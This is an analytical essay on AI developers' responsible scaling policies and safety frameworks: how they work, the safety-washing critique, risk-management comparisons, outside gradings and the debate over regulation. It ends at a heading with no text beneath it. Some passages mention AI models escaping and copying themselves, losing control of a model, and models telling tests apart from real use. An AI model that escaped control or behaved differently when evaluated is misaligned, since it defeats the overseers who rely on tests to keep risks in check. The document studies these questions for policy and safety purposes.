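# Are responsible scaling policies safety-washing and a substitute for regulation?

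## What is a responsible scaling policy, and what do its critics allege?

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states which abilities would make a model dangerous, which safeguards it will have ready before a model gains those abilities, and what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other developers have since published their own, under names such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. "Safety framework" is the general name for all of them, while "the RSP" means Anthropic's. The policies began as voluntary promises, and since the first weeks people have disputed whether they restrain the companies or mostly make them look restrained.

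"Scaling" here means making models more capable, either by using more computing power for training or by improving the algorithms, as Anthropic (2023) defined it in version 1.0 of its policy. A general-purpose model picks up abilities its developer never aimed for. For example, it learns some virology because its training data include scientific papers and books. A developer that wants to keep scaling without knowing exactly what its next model will be able to do can make an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will hold it back until safeguard Y is in place.

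### A worked case: biological weapons

Biology is the natural example. Every safety framework that leading developers had released by July 2025 mentioned it, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

The commitment starts from a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers safeguards. Anthropic's threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using such a weapon. An example is someone with an undergraduate science degree and no weapons expertise.

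Next the developer has to use dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed the line. The easiest kind to run is a set of exam questions. On one such test, about troubleshooting virology experiments, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year. But a model that does well in an exam may still be little help to a novice, so Anthropic also ran controlled trials with people. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, to measure the most the model could contribute. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023, using the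 language models of the day, had found no statistically significant difference.

A good plan on paper still has to be carried out to produce a weapon. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 and saw no benefit from access to Claude, though all the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well. The pilot had eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so it is weak evidence either way.

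A model can cross a threshold in the middle of training, so the timing of tests matters too. Under version 1.0, Anthropic promised to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training compute that gives credit for better techniques. It aimed to design tests that would give early warning, with a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose the warning comes at an effective compute of 1 and the danger begins at 6. A model just below 1 at one test would face its next test just below 4. That test would give the warning while the model still needed about 50% more effective compute to become dangerous. This reasoning assumes that someone can measure the buffer. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

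If a model does cross the threshold, the policy calls for two kinds of safeguard: deployment measures, which stop users from getting dangerous help, and containment measures, which stop thieves from taking the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without safeguards. Anthropic grouped both kinds of measure into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. In the original scheme, ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, ASL-2 covered the Claude of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the kind of model in this example. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined but promised to define each level before training models at the level below it.

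For Claude Opus 4, the ASL-3 deployment measures included classifiers, separate language models that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of biological content. Anthropic also set up offline monitoring, offered rewards to outsiders who found ways round the classifiers, and allowed exemptions for vetted researchers. For security, it limited how fast data could leave its network and required two people to authorise certain actions.

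The last step is the pause. Under version 1.0, if a test showed warning signs and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test was too cautious, the company could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the weights at once and its executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies, called this commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Version 1.0 also had an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer loosen its commitments because of what less careful rivals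 are doing. Anthropic confined it to an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the biological threshold. With the safeguards on, the question of a pause never arose. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) still described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies produced results. In version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped its general pause commitment but kept the ASL-3 safeguards.

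### Where the policies came from

The idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has since renamed itself METR. The researcher Paul Christiano supplied much of the intellectual content. ARC Evals worked the idea out in consultation with developers, and Anthropic thanked it for "substantial advice and collaboration" in the first policy, dated 19 September 2023. A week later the group published its own account, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which lists five things a good policy should cover:

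- Limits: which observations about a model's abilities would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe.
- Protections: which parts of the developer's current safeguards are needed to contain catastrophic risk.
- Evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly.
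- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its commitments, and what prevents rushed or opaque changes to the policy itself.

METR also allowed for an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

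OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Most of the others came after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework for severe risks. Four more companies signed later, and twelve of the twenty have published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six signatories as having published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

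Not all twelve policies contain the full if-then commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found some form of deployment safeguard in all of them, but capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A third of the companies had therefore published a framework without stating when they would stop building a model. That count dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

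### The three charges

Critics call these policies safety-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing that means presenting an activity as safer than it is in order to win trust. The accusation requires both a gap between appearance and reality and an intent to win trust, and the intent is much harder to prove.

It also leaves room for honest failure, since a policy can be sincere but inadequate. METR warned at the start that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch the early signs without constant false alarms. A year later Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low, but an error of that kind could leave a dangerous model without safeguards even if everyone involved meant well. Conversely, a company might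 adopt a policy purely to please legislators and still end up with classifiers that block weapons advice. Since outsiders can rarely see motives, the charges are better framed in terms of conduct and effects. Critics, among them Simeon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI, make three such charges.

**The name lent legitimacy to continued scaling.** Calling a policy "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling can be responsible and hints that the company's own scaling is. The phrase spread quickly, and by the end of September 2023 METR could cite a speech by Britain's technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator that discussed it. The charge would gain support from evidence that officials, investors or prospective employees accepted further scaling because a policy existed, without looking at what was in it. It would be stronger still if a company had advertised its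 policy while its own staff thought the risks unacceptable. It would be weaker if these audiences had read the policies sceptically, or if publishing one had brought a company closer scrutiny than its rivals got. Of the twelve published policies, only Anthropic's has "responsible" in its title, which limits the charge if it is only about that word. Four of the others have "safety", however, which may reassure people just as well.

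**Companies can reinterpret their own thresholds.** Anthropic's biological threshold depends on the word "significantly". OpenAI's depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Each company writes its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment of twelve companies, concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited the companies with fuller frameworks but judged that these "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

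Vague wording lets a company reinterpret its policy, but it does not prove that any company has done so. Stronger evidence would be a company moving a threshold or weakening a safeguard just as a model was about to trigger it, or always settling a run of doubtful results in its own favour. Doubtful results that led to stricter safeguards, as with Claude Opus 4, would be evidence against the charge. That case is only a mild test, though. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so the case shows little about what a company does when caution is expensive.

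**Critics allege that the policies displaced binding rules**, either by reducing demand for them or by weakening those that passed. Some readers feared almost immediately that METR's account of RSPs would be taken to mean that they were a good substitute for regulation. METR edited the account on 26 October 2023 to reject that idea "now or in the future". Defenders answer that the policies were pilots that companies could write, test and revise faster than any legislature could act, and that regulators could then take over the procedures that worked and hire people who had run them. Anthropic hoped from the beginning that its policy would inform legislation in this way.

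Even if METR had good intentions, the policies could still have served as a substitute for regulation. That charge would be stronger if lawmakers cited voluntary policies as a reason to wait, if companies lobbied against a bill by pointing to their own frameworks, or if laws required only what companies were already doing. It would be weaker if laws built on the policies by adding duties or penalties that the companies had not chosen.

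Some evidence fits both accounts. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI write that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is what the pilot defence predicted. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks in which they describe their own thresholds, so a critic can reply that the companies' template limited how strict the law could be. Which reading is right depends on what legislators would have passed if no company had published a policy. The best available evidence on that is what the drafts of these laws contained before the companies began to lobby.

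## Do these policies meet ordinary standards of risk management?

Nuclear operators and aircraft makers have decades of practice at deciding how much danger is acceptable. Five weeks after Anthropic published its first policy, Simeon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued that the people behind RSPs had paid little attention to that practice. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mostly nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies. Campos liked the ideas that a company should have to meet stated requirements before it continues and that it should test its models rigorously. But he objected that the policies left out the steps that would show whether the requirements were strict enough.

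### The six steps

The goal of risk management, as Campos describes it, is to show that a risk is below an acceptable level. "We don't know" therefore counts as a failure, and the less a company understands its system, the harder it is to claim that the system is safe. Most dangerous industries follow some version of six steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm the organisation will accept. One of Campos's examples is a 1% chance of killing more than 1% of people.
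2. Identify the risks, using systematic methods to get as close as possible to a full list.
3. Assess how likely and how severe each risk is, and compare the result with the tolerance.
4. Treat the risks by changing the project until all of them are within the tolerance. For an AI model, this could mean taking away its internet access or narrowing what it is for.
5. Monitor the project to check that the assessment still holds and that nobody has missed anything major.
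6. Report the risks and the measures taken, especially to the people who would suffer the harm.

Campos puts dangerous-capability evaluations, the core of an RSP, in the fifth step. He objects that companies use them in place of the third step, risk assessment. An evaluation can show that a model could help with a weapon, but a risk assessment is needed to estimate how often someone would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die.

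In one example, METR's account of RSPs drew the danger line at a model that could make most people with any life sciences degree about as good at developing a bioweapon as PhD specialists are without AI. Campos asked why the line was at a majority, and whether it would be fine if only 10% of these graduates could do it. In a country with a million of them, that would be 100,000 people. A company with a stated risk tolerance could at least try to work out whether that was too many.

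### The comparison with ISO 31000

Campos then set METR's five elements beside ISO 31000, the general risk-management guidelines of the International Organization for Standardization.

| METR's element | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing from RSPs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Risk criteria: how much risk of what type the organisation will take, and how it will measure likelihood and consequences | A risk threshold with a likelihood attached, and so any argument that a model which passes its tests is safe |
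| Protections and evaluation | Analysis of risk sources, scenarios, likelihoods and controls, then comparison with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including risks from several capabilities acting together |
| Response | Treatment plans, with options such as not starting the activity or removing the source of the risk | A way to tell whether the safeguards bring the risk down far enough |
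| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Much less, though Anthropic planned to report after deployment, when people would already have borne much of the risk |

Theft shows the gap under "Response" most clearly. Campos thought Russia or China would have a significant chance of stealing a model protected by Anthropic's ASL-3 security, and he knew of no supporter of RSPs who denied it. A risk manager would next ask what the thieves might do with the model and how likely that was. Anthropic chose its ASL-3 safeguards while it was still working out how to measure biological risk, so it could not have based them on that measurement.

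Campos cited nuclear accidents to explain why the missing search for unlisted dangers matters. At Fukushima many things went wrong at once, and at Chernobyl the engineers had not believed the accident was possible. A company that tests only for dangers already on its list could miss either kind of failure. Separately from the comparison with ISO, Campos also objected to the word "responsible" and to METR's escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause".

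The comparison is less damning than the table suggests. Campos conceded that risk managers in other industries, such as medical devices, consider these ISO standards extremely weak, and that adapting them to general-purpose AI would take a lot of work. He also allowed for qualitative likelihood scales with bands that span orders of magnitude, so a company could follow ISO 31000 without publishing a precise probability. It would still have to say how much risk it was willing to take, which Anthropic had not done.

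### How unlikely is "unlikely"?

Anthropic wrote in its first policy that an ASL-3 model posed no threat of escaping and copying itself, because it was "unlikely" to be able to survive in the real world and "unlikely" to overcome even simple security measures. Campos replied that it makes a huge difference whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found the first two figures alarming and doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a figure below 1 in 1,000.

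The following figures are illustrative and come from neither Anthropic nor Campos. Suppose four developers each run a model for three years, and each model has a probability p of escaping in any given year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one escape in those twelve developer-years is 1 − (1 − p)¹².

| Meaning of "unlikely", per developer per year | Chance of at least one escape |
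|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 72% |
| 1 in 100 | about 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1.2% |

Real developers use similar methods and defences, so their failures would tend to happen together. That would make at least one escape less likely than the table suggests, and several at once more likely. Anthropic's sentence can also be read more generously. A model has to get past the security and then survive outside, so two independent chances of 1 in 10 would give a combined chance of 1 in 100. But the skills that help with one task probably help with the other, which would put the combined chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Nobody outside the company could tell which of these it meant.

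Nuclear regulators do set a numerical limit on risk. Campos cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that a reactor design have a theoretical core-damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. American utilities ask for 1 in 100,000, and the best operating plants reach about 1 in a million.

For a comparable AI figure, he asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Their estimates were above 1% and as high as 5%, assuming developers remained as poor at measuring capabilities as they were then. Even 1% is a hundred times the regulator's limit for core damage, a far smaller harm than extinction.

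These estimates deserve little weight. Campos did not say how many people he asked or how they arrived at their answers, and a critic's acquaintances are not a neutral sample. Events since then also provide little evidence for or against the estimates. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Even if the annual risk of extinction had been 5% from that day, the chance of surviving the next year and a half would have been over 90%.

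Campos wanted a proper version of the same exercise. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk-management experts and AI risk experts who represented the range of views and had no conflicts of interest. For a system classed as ASL-3, the panel would estimate:

- the annual chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran steals it;
- the chance, if one of them does, that the model leaks or that someone uses it for bioweapons or large-scale cyberattacks;
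- the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 evaluations give a warning;
- the annual chance of a catastrophe through misuse.

The panel would publish its methods and results, though it might keep the answers about theft private. Campos offered to help organise the panel with forecasters and AI experts he was already working with.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, commented on Campos's post that he found it "very frustrating". He agreed that current RSPs were insufficient, but thought the real dispute was about how RSPs would affect later regulation, which Campos had covered in one short paragraph.

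Campos wrote that governments should adopt only an extremely ambitious version of RSPs, mostly because there would be little time to update the rules before the risks rose. He predicted that companies would push a weak version on policymakers, who would struggle to tell it from a strong one. Hubinger thought that putting RSPs into law early would make stricter laws easier to pass later. He expected AI's growing economic impact to create repeated opportunities for legislation.

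The two men agreed that the policies fell short but disagreed about how much time was left. The shortfall matters even on Hubinger's view, because a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks cannot enforce a risk limit if none of those frameworks sets one.

### Would the numbers mean anything?

One reason for leaving probabilities out is that they may be falsely precise. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 0.1% a year could be a guess, and a company could choose the guess that suited it.

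Campos answered that the nuclear industry had the same problem in the 1970s. Its plants had not failed often enough to reveal a failure rate, so scientists, companies and the public could each believe what they liked. People estimated the risks anyway, and Campos thinks that doing this repeatedly makes an industry more cautious. But he also says that engineers can bound a nuclear plant's risk because they understand how plants work and fail, and that nobody understands large language models in this way. The nuclear history is therefore a stronger reason to start estimating AI risks than to trust the first estimates.

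The objection is also no reason to avoid stating a risk tolerance. A company can decide how much risk to accept before it has measured anything. If it then cannot show that its model is within that limit, it ought to tell people so.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tested how far safety thresholds can be quantified. They wanted minimum thresholds that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check, though each company could set stricter ones. For misuse, they use expected harm as the common unit. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then add the results for all routes and subtract the harm that would happen without AI.

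Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of that comes from phishing and other common crime, where AI also helps the defenders, but their calculation leaves out defence. Most of the inputs are, by their own account, guesses, so the total could be badly wrong. However, it would have to be almost seventy times too high for the true added cost to fall below $1 billion, their reference point for catastrophic harm.

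The threshold they propose does not depend on these sums. A model would cross it by completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, within a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had managed this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April 2026, did it in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did it in six of ten in the more recent of its two evaluations, so a common threshold would have applied to both. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, so the company classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's RSP had none, so Mythos Preview triggered nothing under it despite succeeding more often, regardless of what the company chose to do about it.

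However, one lucky run could still decide the matter under this rule. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success is enough to raise it above zero.

The researchers could not set a threshold for biological weapons because there are almost no sophisticated biological attacks to compare an estimate with, whereas a cyber estimate can be checked against breach reports and simulated attacks. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each. A model that is brilliant at planning may add little overall, because raising the planning stage from a 50% chance to certainty only doubles the attack's overall chance of success.

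The most relevant measurements come from Anthropic's trials of how much a model improves people's written protocols. Scores were 1.82 times higher with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times higher with Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may all be noise. The charge of false precision is strong for biological risk, which companies' frameworks cover more consistently than any other risk.

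For models that automate AI research and so speed up AI development, Anterola and colleagues based their threshold on the minimum common to the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, not on an estimate of harm. A model meets it by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. A company can therefore adopt a numerical threshold without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

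Parts of the assessment that Campos proposed now exist. SaferAI has developed a method that combines expert panels, language models that simulate experts, and computer simulation of the uncertainty. But human experts had estimated AI's contribution in only one of the nine cyber scenarios that Anterola and colleagues drew on. That scenario was a ransomware attack on a smaller business.

### How the policies score

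Campos and his colleagues at SaferAI later graded the companies. Their first ratings, which TIME reported in October 2024, covered six companies' testing for flaws and strategies for managing risk. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2 out of 5, or "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and xAI scored 0. Campos told the magazine that the ratings were a stopgap until governments did such assessments themselves.

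*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) then adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. SaferAI based a new rating system on this framework. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a company needs more than 4 out of 5 for "strong" risk management, and every company scored far below that.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, is the most detailed grading. They derived 65 criteria from the 2025 scheme and scored each of the twelve published frameworks on every criterion from 0 to 100%. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two more checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.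 Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion to see what a company would score by copying its peers.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
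| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The twelve companies scored lowest in the areas where Campos had found gaps in 2023. Nine scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Among the measures for treating risk, safeguards against losing control of a model scored lowest, with a median of 6%. No company gave a measurable standard for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to get round them.

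There are good reasons not to read much into the percentages. Campos is one of the paper's authors, so critics of the frameworks were grading them against their own scheme. The paper also discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues graded documents and took them at face value, so a company could gain marks for a threshold set far too high, or lose them for good work it had not written down. Nobody has graded a nuclear operator on the same scale, so a score of 34% does not show how far a company is from nuclear standards. The individual zeros are more informative, because a reader can check them against the text.

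Other assessors have come to similar conclusions. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world effects, so companies' risk thresholds are often implicit in how they respond. Campos made a similar point about the life sciences graduates. In the next edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes evaluations a worse substitute for a full risk assessment. Malcolm Murray, who worked on the SaferAI gradings, led one of the 2026 edition's chapters, so that edition is not wholly independent of SaferAI.

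The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' research and conduct as well as their frameworks. The summer 2026 edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. No company scored above a C+ overall, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed.

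### Did later versions fix the gaps?

Companies have done about half of what Campos asked on risk thresholds. Some now say what harm they are trying to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined severity with a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 10 chance of thousands of deaths or only a 1 in 10,000 chance. Google DeepMind even removed a figure from one of its thresholds, which had been a model that substantially sped up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates".

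Several companies also judge their risk against their rivals' risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* names six whose frameworks indicate this: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a comparison shows how much danger one more model adds, but it sets no upper limit on risk. If companies' rules allowed each new model to be 10% riskier than the last rival's, ten such increases would multiply the risk by 2.6.

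Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so their scores do not cover the changes made in 2026. Since version 3.0, the policy has required Risk Reports, periodic assessments of overall risk, which brings Anthropic closer to Campos's third step. Under version 3.2, as Anterola and colleagues describe it, a developer should argue convincingly that its model does not significantly increase the likelihood of small groups causing catastrophic harm. This standard does address likelihood, but it is still loose because "significantly" is as vague as "unlikely" was in 2023.

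OpenAI's search for unknown risks has weakened. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI set up a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. By the time Stelling and colleagues graded the current version, no company had a process for finding new kinds of risk.

Supporters of RSPs had told Campos that the first versions were only a start and that later ones would be more ambitious. He asked them to name any industry where this had happened within five years, and said that aviation had taken decades of crashes. Three years later, the policies are longer and more detailed, but the two gaps he put first remain. Immature science may excuse some of this. Even the best practices combined score only 39% on analysing risk, so there may be no good method yet. Immature science is a poor excuse for weak governance, where the same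 combination scores 75% and banks and nuclear operators have long had the necessary structures. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

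## Did the word "responsible" lend legitimacy to continued scaling?

Campos feared that the name "responsible scaling" would hide gaps like these, which do less harm if everyone knows about them. A safety test is supposed to decide whether a company may scale further, but the name implies that scaling is acceptable before anyone has run the test. Campos also thought the name gave policymakers the false impression that companies had the risks under control. He wrote that the accurate name for a policy that left a 1% chance of catastrophe would be "catastrophic scaling".

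He proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. He also wanted every policy to open with a disclaimer. In it, the company would admit that it had made these commitments alone and during a race, that it could not show they were enough to manage catastrophic risks, and that governments should not adopt them as public policy. The policy would then refer to a second document, for regulators to use, with the measures the company did think sufficient.

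Other people in the AI safety field disliked the name too. Akash Wasil, who had commented on a draft of Campos's post, summed up the companies' pitch as a request to keep scaling, branded as "this nice catchy thing called Responsible Scaling". He was not convinced that anyone was diluting the policy debate on purpose. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written conversation from 2023, one speaker said the phrase made three false assumptions: that the speed of scaling matters most for acting responsibly, that responsible scaling is clearly possible, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. The other speaker agreed that the phrase was misleading but doubted that it did much harm.

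The first speaker also objected to METR's definition, which said that an RSP "specifies" what level of capabilities a developer can handle safely. A document can only record what the developer believes that level to be, and the second speaker suggested adding the word "claim" to make this clear. Anthropic later made the same slip in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which described the company's safeguards as measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", nearly the opposite of Campos's disclaimer.

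In 2023, though, Anthropic's commitment to pause made its policy stricter than the name suggested. The argument against the name became stronger in 2026, when Anthropic dropped that commitment but kept the name, as in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, now says he does not expect any leading AI company to pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. If he is right, the companies had decided in advance to keep scaling.

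The rewrite partly met one of Campos's requests. Anthropic now lists its recommendations for the whole industry separately from its own plans. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the changes, that he wants these recommendations to be ones governments could adopt and enforce. He also writes that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis. Campos had wanted companies to say much the same at the top of the policies themselves.

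### How the phrase spread

The British government endorsed a version of the phrase on 27 October 2023, two days after Campos's post and just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its guidance, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, described nine kinds of safety practice for leading developers, and the first was "responsible capability scaling". METR and Anthropic had introduced the original phrase a month earlier.

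However, the officials had taken more than the name. Under that heading, they asked developers to assess risks before building or releasing a model, to set risk thresholds in advance and to prepare to pause if their safeguards were not ready. Campos had found that the companies' policies lacked risk thresholds. The guidance was voluntary, so it may still have made scaling look better supervised than it was, but the officials had thought about what a policy should contain.

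Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose press release had used the phrase, introduced SB 1047 a few months later. The bill would have made developers legally liable for some of the harms their models caused, so the phrase had not persuaded him to leave safety to the companies.

Other developers avoided the phrase "responsible scaling". OpenAI first spoke of a "risk-informed development policy" before it settled on "Preparedness Framework", and Meta chose "Frontier AI Framework". The objection to the word "responsible" does not apply to these names or to Google DeepMind's, though "Preparedness" does imply that dangerous models are coming and that the company will be ready for them. A modest title does not show how a company behaves in practice. Meta's implies nothing about safety, yet SaferAI rated the company's risk management "very weak" in 2024.

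Campos's broader complaint, that a published policy can make the risks look covered when they are not, applies whatever the policy is called. A more informative name would describe what the policy does. The first speaker in the 2023 conversation proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which each company would say when it would stop and when it would start again. The second speaker preferred this to "RSP" but noted that it omitted the safeguards, which often determine whether a pause is needed. A third of the companies had policies that gave no conditions for halting development, so the name would also have been inaccurate for them.

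### Did the policies draw people away from direct limits?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Karnofsky's post in 2026 that the whole approach misdirected the AI safety field, whatever companies called it.

According to Habryka, the field had to choose between two plans about three years earlier. He and others wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and to press for direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Others thought it was too early for that because policymakers and company staff did not yet believe in the danger, so they planned to ask for conditional promises instead. Most of the field's resources went into the second plan. Some people built up organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which could develop tests for whether the conditions had been met. Others went to work inside companies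 and governments on what should happen once they were.

When another commenter said he was exaggerating, Habryka estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding outside the AI companies had gone into plans of this kind. He called this his "sense" and gave no count, but he had assessed grants to both METR and Apollo and remembered that the case for RSPs was central to those discussions.

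Habryka concluded that the plan had failed: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." This is too strong, since most of the published policies contain capability thresholds and some companies have added safeguards on reaching them. But Habryka mainly wanted commitments that would slow AI development, and he could point to Anthropic's retreat from the clearest example of such a commitment.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, disputed the claim about talent. She wrote that only two or three of METR's current employees had been working full time on technical AI safety before they joined. Another commenter named fourteen staff members with earlier ties to the field. Barnes accepted that her first wording had been misleading, but replied that most of them had never held a full-time technical safety job. She then named about thirty people at Anthropic who had.

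Barnes answers only part of Habryka's complaint with her figures. A new graduate who joins METR has not left another safety job, but might otherwise have gone into advocacy. Habryka made this point himself, and he thinks the field is shorter of generalists and communicators than of technical researchers. Her comparison does suggest that he was wrong to focus on METR, because if RSPs drew technical researchers away from other work, they probably drew more of them to Anthropic.

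It is also somewhat unclear what the people at METR and Apollo were working toward. Barnes said METR aimed to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. She thought this aim had been fairly constant, though she might have emphasized conditional commitments more in the past. Someone who appears to be Karnofsky wrote in a reply that dangerous-capability evaluations drew interest before if-then commitments did and had always attracted more resources. Evaluations are also useful to a government that wants direct limits, so money spent on them may still have helped Habryka's side.

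One commenter told Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. But the commenter also disagreed with significant parts of what Habryka was now saying, so the concession was about Habryka's earlier warnings and cannot support the 60% estimate.

### The case that RSPs made stopping thinkable

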